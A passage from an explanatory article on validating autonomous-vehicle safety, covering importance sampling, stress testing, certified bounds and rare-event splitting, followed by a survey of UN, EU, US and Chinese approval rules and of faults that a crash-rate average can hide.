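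This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. Because the simulator also runs faster than real time and on many processors at once, O'Kelly and colleagues estimated the gain over road testing at 10 to 300 times per processor. The gain in precision was smaller for some events. At the strictest threshold in one experiment, 100,000 ordinary simulations gave a probability of 20 in a million with a standard error of 14 in a million, and 100,000 reweighted ones gave 19.8 with a standard error of 8.9. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.5 times as many simulations to match that precision.

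Later work achieved much larger gains. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data, leaving only those that mattered for safety. They then tested a real automated car among simulated traffic on physical test tracks and found that their method sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

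Speeding up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 would reduce the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated to between 275,000 and 2,750. But the resulting estimate would apply only to the modelled traffic, so it would carry over any error in the traffic model.

### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling can also misestimate the crash rate in the model's own traffic. Suppose the policy in the cut-in example also crashes whenever it meets debris on the road, which happens on one trip in 5,000. The true crash rate is then 3 in 10,000. If the altered distribution never produces debris, the estimate stays at 1 in 10,000 and its reported error stays at 4%.

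The problem remains if the sampler produces debris but too rarely. If it does so on one trip in 100,000, 10,000 simulations have a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate is again three times too low. In the other 10% of cases, a single debris crash, with a weight of 20, pushes the estimate to 21 in 10,000, which is seven times too high. The method is correct on average, but a developer who runs it once will probably underestimate the risk.

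The results of O'Kelly and colleagues may show some of this effect. Their reweighted estimate is lower than the ordinary one in seven of eight combinations of policy and threshold. For a camera-based policy at one threshold, the reweighted estimate was 19 in 100,000, compared with 43 for the ordinary one. The thresholds overlap, so the eight comparisons are not independent, and chance may explain much of the pattern. But starting conditions varied less under the learned distribution than in the original traffic, which makes unusual failures easier to miss.

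A simple precaution is to draw half of the trips from the unaltered traffic model. No weight can then exceed 2, and in the debris example the chance of seeing at least one debris crash rises from 10% to 63%. This needs at most about twice as many simulations as ordinary sampling, and usually far fewer.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) and *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) aim for an upper bound instead. They train a neural network to draw a boundary around the failures, then estimate the probability of landing inside it. If the boundary encloses every failure, this probability is at least as high as the failure rate. Showing that the boundary encloses every failure requires some knowledge of how the system fails. For example, if shorter gaps are always more dangerous and the policy survives a cut-in at eight metres,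 cut-ins can cause crashes only below eight metres. The probability of a gap that short is then an upper bound on the crash rate from cut-ins. This reasoning doesn't work for a camera that misreads one particular pattern of light.

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) breaks a rare failure into more common steps. It estimates how often the safety margin falls below a first threshold, then how often the trips that reach this threshold also reach the next, and so on. Six steps with a probability of 10% each multiply to one in a million, and 1,000 simulations per step would need only about 6,000 in total. The method outperformed both ordinary and importance sampling on several driving rules. It works best when the margin shrinks gradually, because the margin can't guide the search toward a failure that occurs suddenly from a seemingly safe state.

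ADV-0 uses importance sampling to choose training scenes, not to estimate a crash rate, and its settings would be poorly suited to estimating one. At its sampling temperature of 0.1, if two candidate paths differ by one point in estimated return, the one rated milder is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen. Failures on paths wrongly rated as mild would therefore almost never appear in the sample.

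Rare-event simulation can also supply part of a certificate, because importance sampling can estimate the average in the KL-ball bound from far fewer trips.

### The methods compared

| Method | Question it answers | Direction of error | Key assumption | Meaning of an empty result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | Can the policy fail, and how? | Missed failures make the policy look too safe | The simulated failure could also happen on the road | The search found no failure, which sets no limit on the failure rate |
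| Rare-event estimation | How often does it fail in modelled traffic? | Usually too low if the sampler neglects a type of failure | The traffic model is accurate and the sampler reaches every type of failure | Little, unless the sampler covers all failures well |
| Worst-case certificate | How badly can it perform in any world of a stated set? | Too pessimistic if the assumptions hold | The real world lies inside the set | If the method finds no proof, the policy may still be safe |
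| Real-world sampling | How often does it fail on trips like those tested? | The stated limit is wrong with at most a stated probability | The test trips are a fair and independent sample | With no failures in $n$ trips, the failure rate is below $3/n$ at 95% confidence |

### What approval bodies ask for

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The first text is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States and China can build into their own rules. The second, the draft UN Regulation No. 185, would let countries approve vehicles under common provisions and recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect after six months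 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts require a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, rather than a proven bound. In a UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after launch than on strict tests with pass marks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, similarly notes that the technical regulation sets no single performance figure.

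The vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, and no approach is presumed better than another. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, objects that the comparison is not enough without objective criteria for measuring it.

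UL 4600, an American industry standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, likewise calls for a safety case and lists topics the case should address, but sets no pass mark for safety on the road.

The EU comes closest to setting a numerical safety limit. Its 2022 regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may use other measures and must define their own acceptance criteria. At an average of 25 mph, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the US rate. Demonstrating this rate by driving alone would take about 750 million miles without a death, so a manufacturer has to rely mostly on other evidence. The regulation provides for an audit, tests of important scenarios, checks on whether simulations are credible, and reports after launch. The European Transport Safety Council objected to the draft because it let manufacturers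 decide how safe their own vehicles had to be. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly steps in after problems appear on the road. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments on how the UN draft might inform American rules. Consumer Reports replied that safety cases would need independent review, because otherwise the manufacturer alone would decide whether its vehicle was safe enough. China plans more detailed tests. Its draft mandatory national standard, which was awaiting approval as of June 2026, adds uniform test scenarios to the UN approach, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026).

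A safety case can include a certified bound as evidence, and the manufacturer must then support the bound's assumptions too. This seems a sensible use of certificates, because a reviewer can see exactly what to check. But a safety case can also rest on vaguer arguments, and its value then depends heavily on how sceptical the reviewer is.

### Faults that an average hides

Regulators have good reason not to rely on a single bound. Koopman and Widen argue that an acceptably safe vehicle must meet several criteria, including lower overall risk than human drivers, no shift of risk onto vulnerable people and no negligent driving by the computer. Suppose human drivers kill eight vehicle occupants and two pedestrians over some distance. An automated fleet that killed two occupants and four pedestrians over the same distance would reduce total deaths by 40% but double pedestrian deaths, and a bound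 on total deaths would reflect only the reduction.

Averages also hide specific faults, as the freeway incidents with Waymo's cars showed. Suppose a policy crashes whenever it meets a trailer reversing across the road, which happens on one trip in 200,000. A random test would need about 200,000 trips to include one such trailer. A stress test that tries unusual vehicles could find the fault in an afternoon, and engineers could use the recorded failure to see what to fix.

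Stress testing is especially useful for checking software updates. Lee's differential version of adaptive stress testing searches for situations where one system fails and another doesn't. A developer could use it to look for crashes that the new software causes and the old software avoids, even if the new software is safer on average.

Engineers can also use the failures for training. Fine-tuning PlanTF, a learned trajectory planner, with ADV-0's attacks reduced its crash rate in simulation from 35.7% to 26.3%. The improvement may be limited to situations close to those the search found, so the developer should test the retrained policy on new ones, preferably with a different search method.
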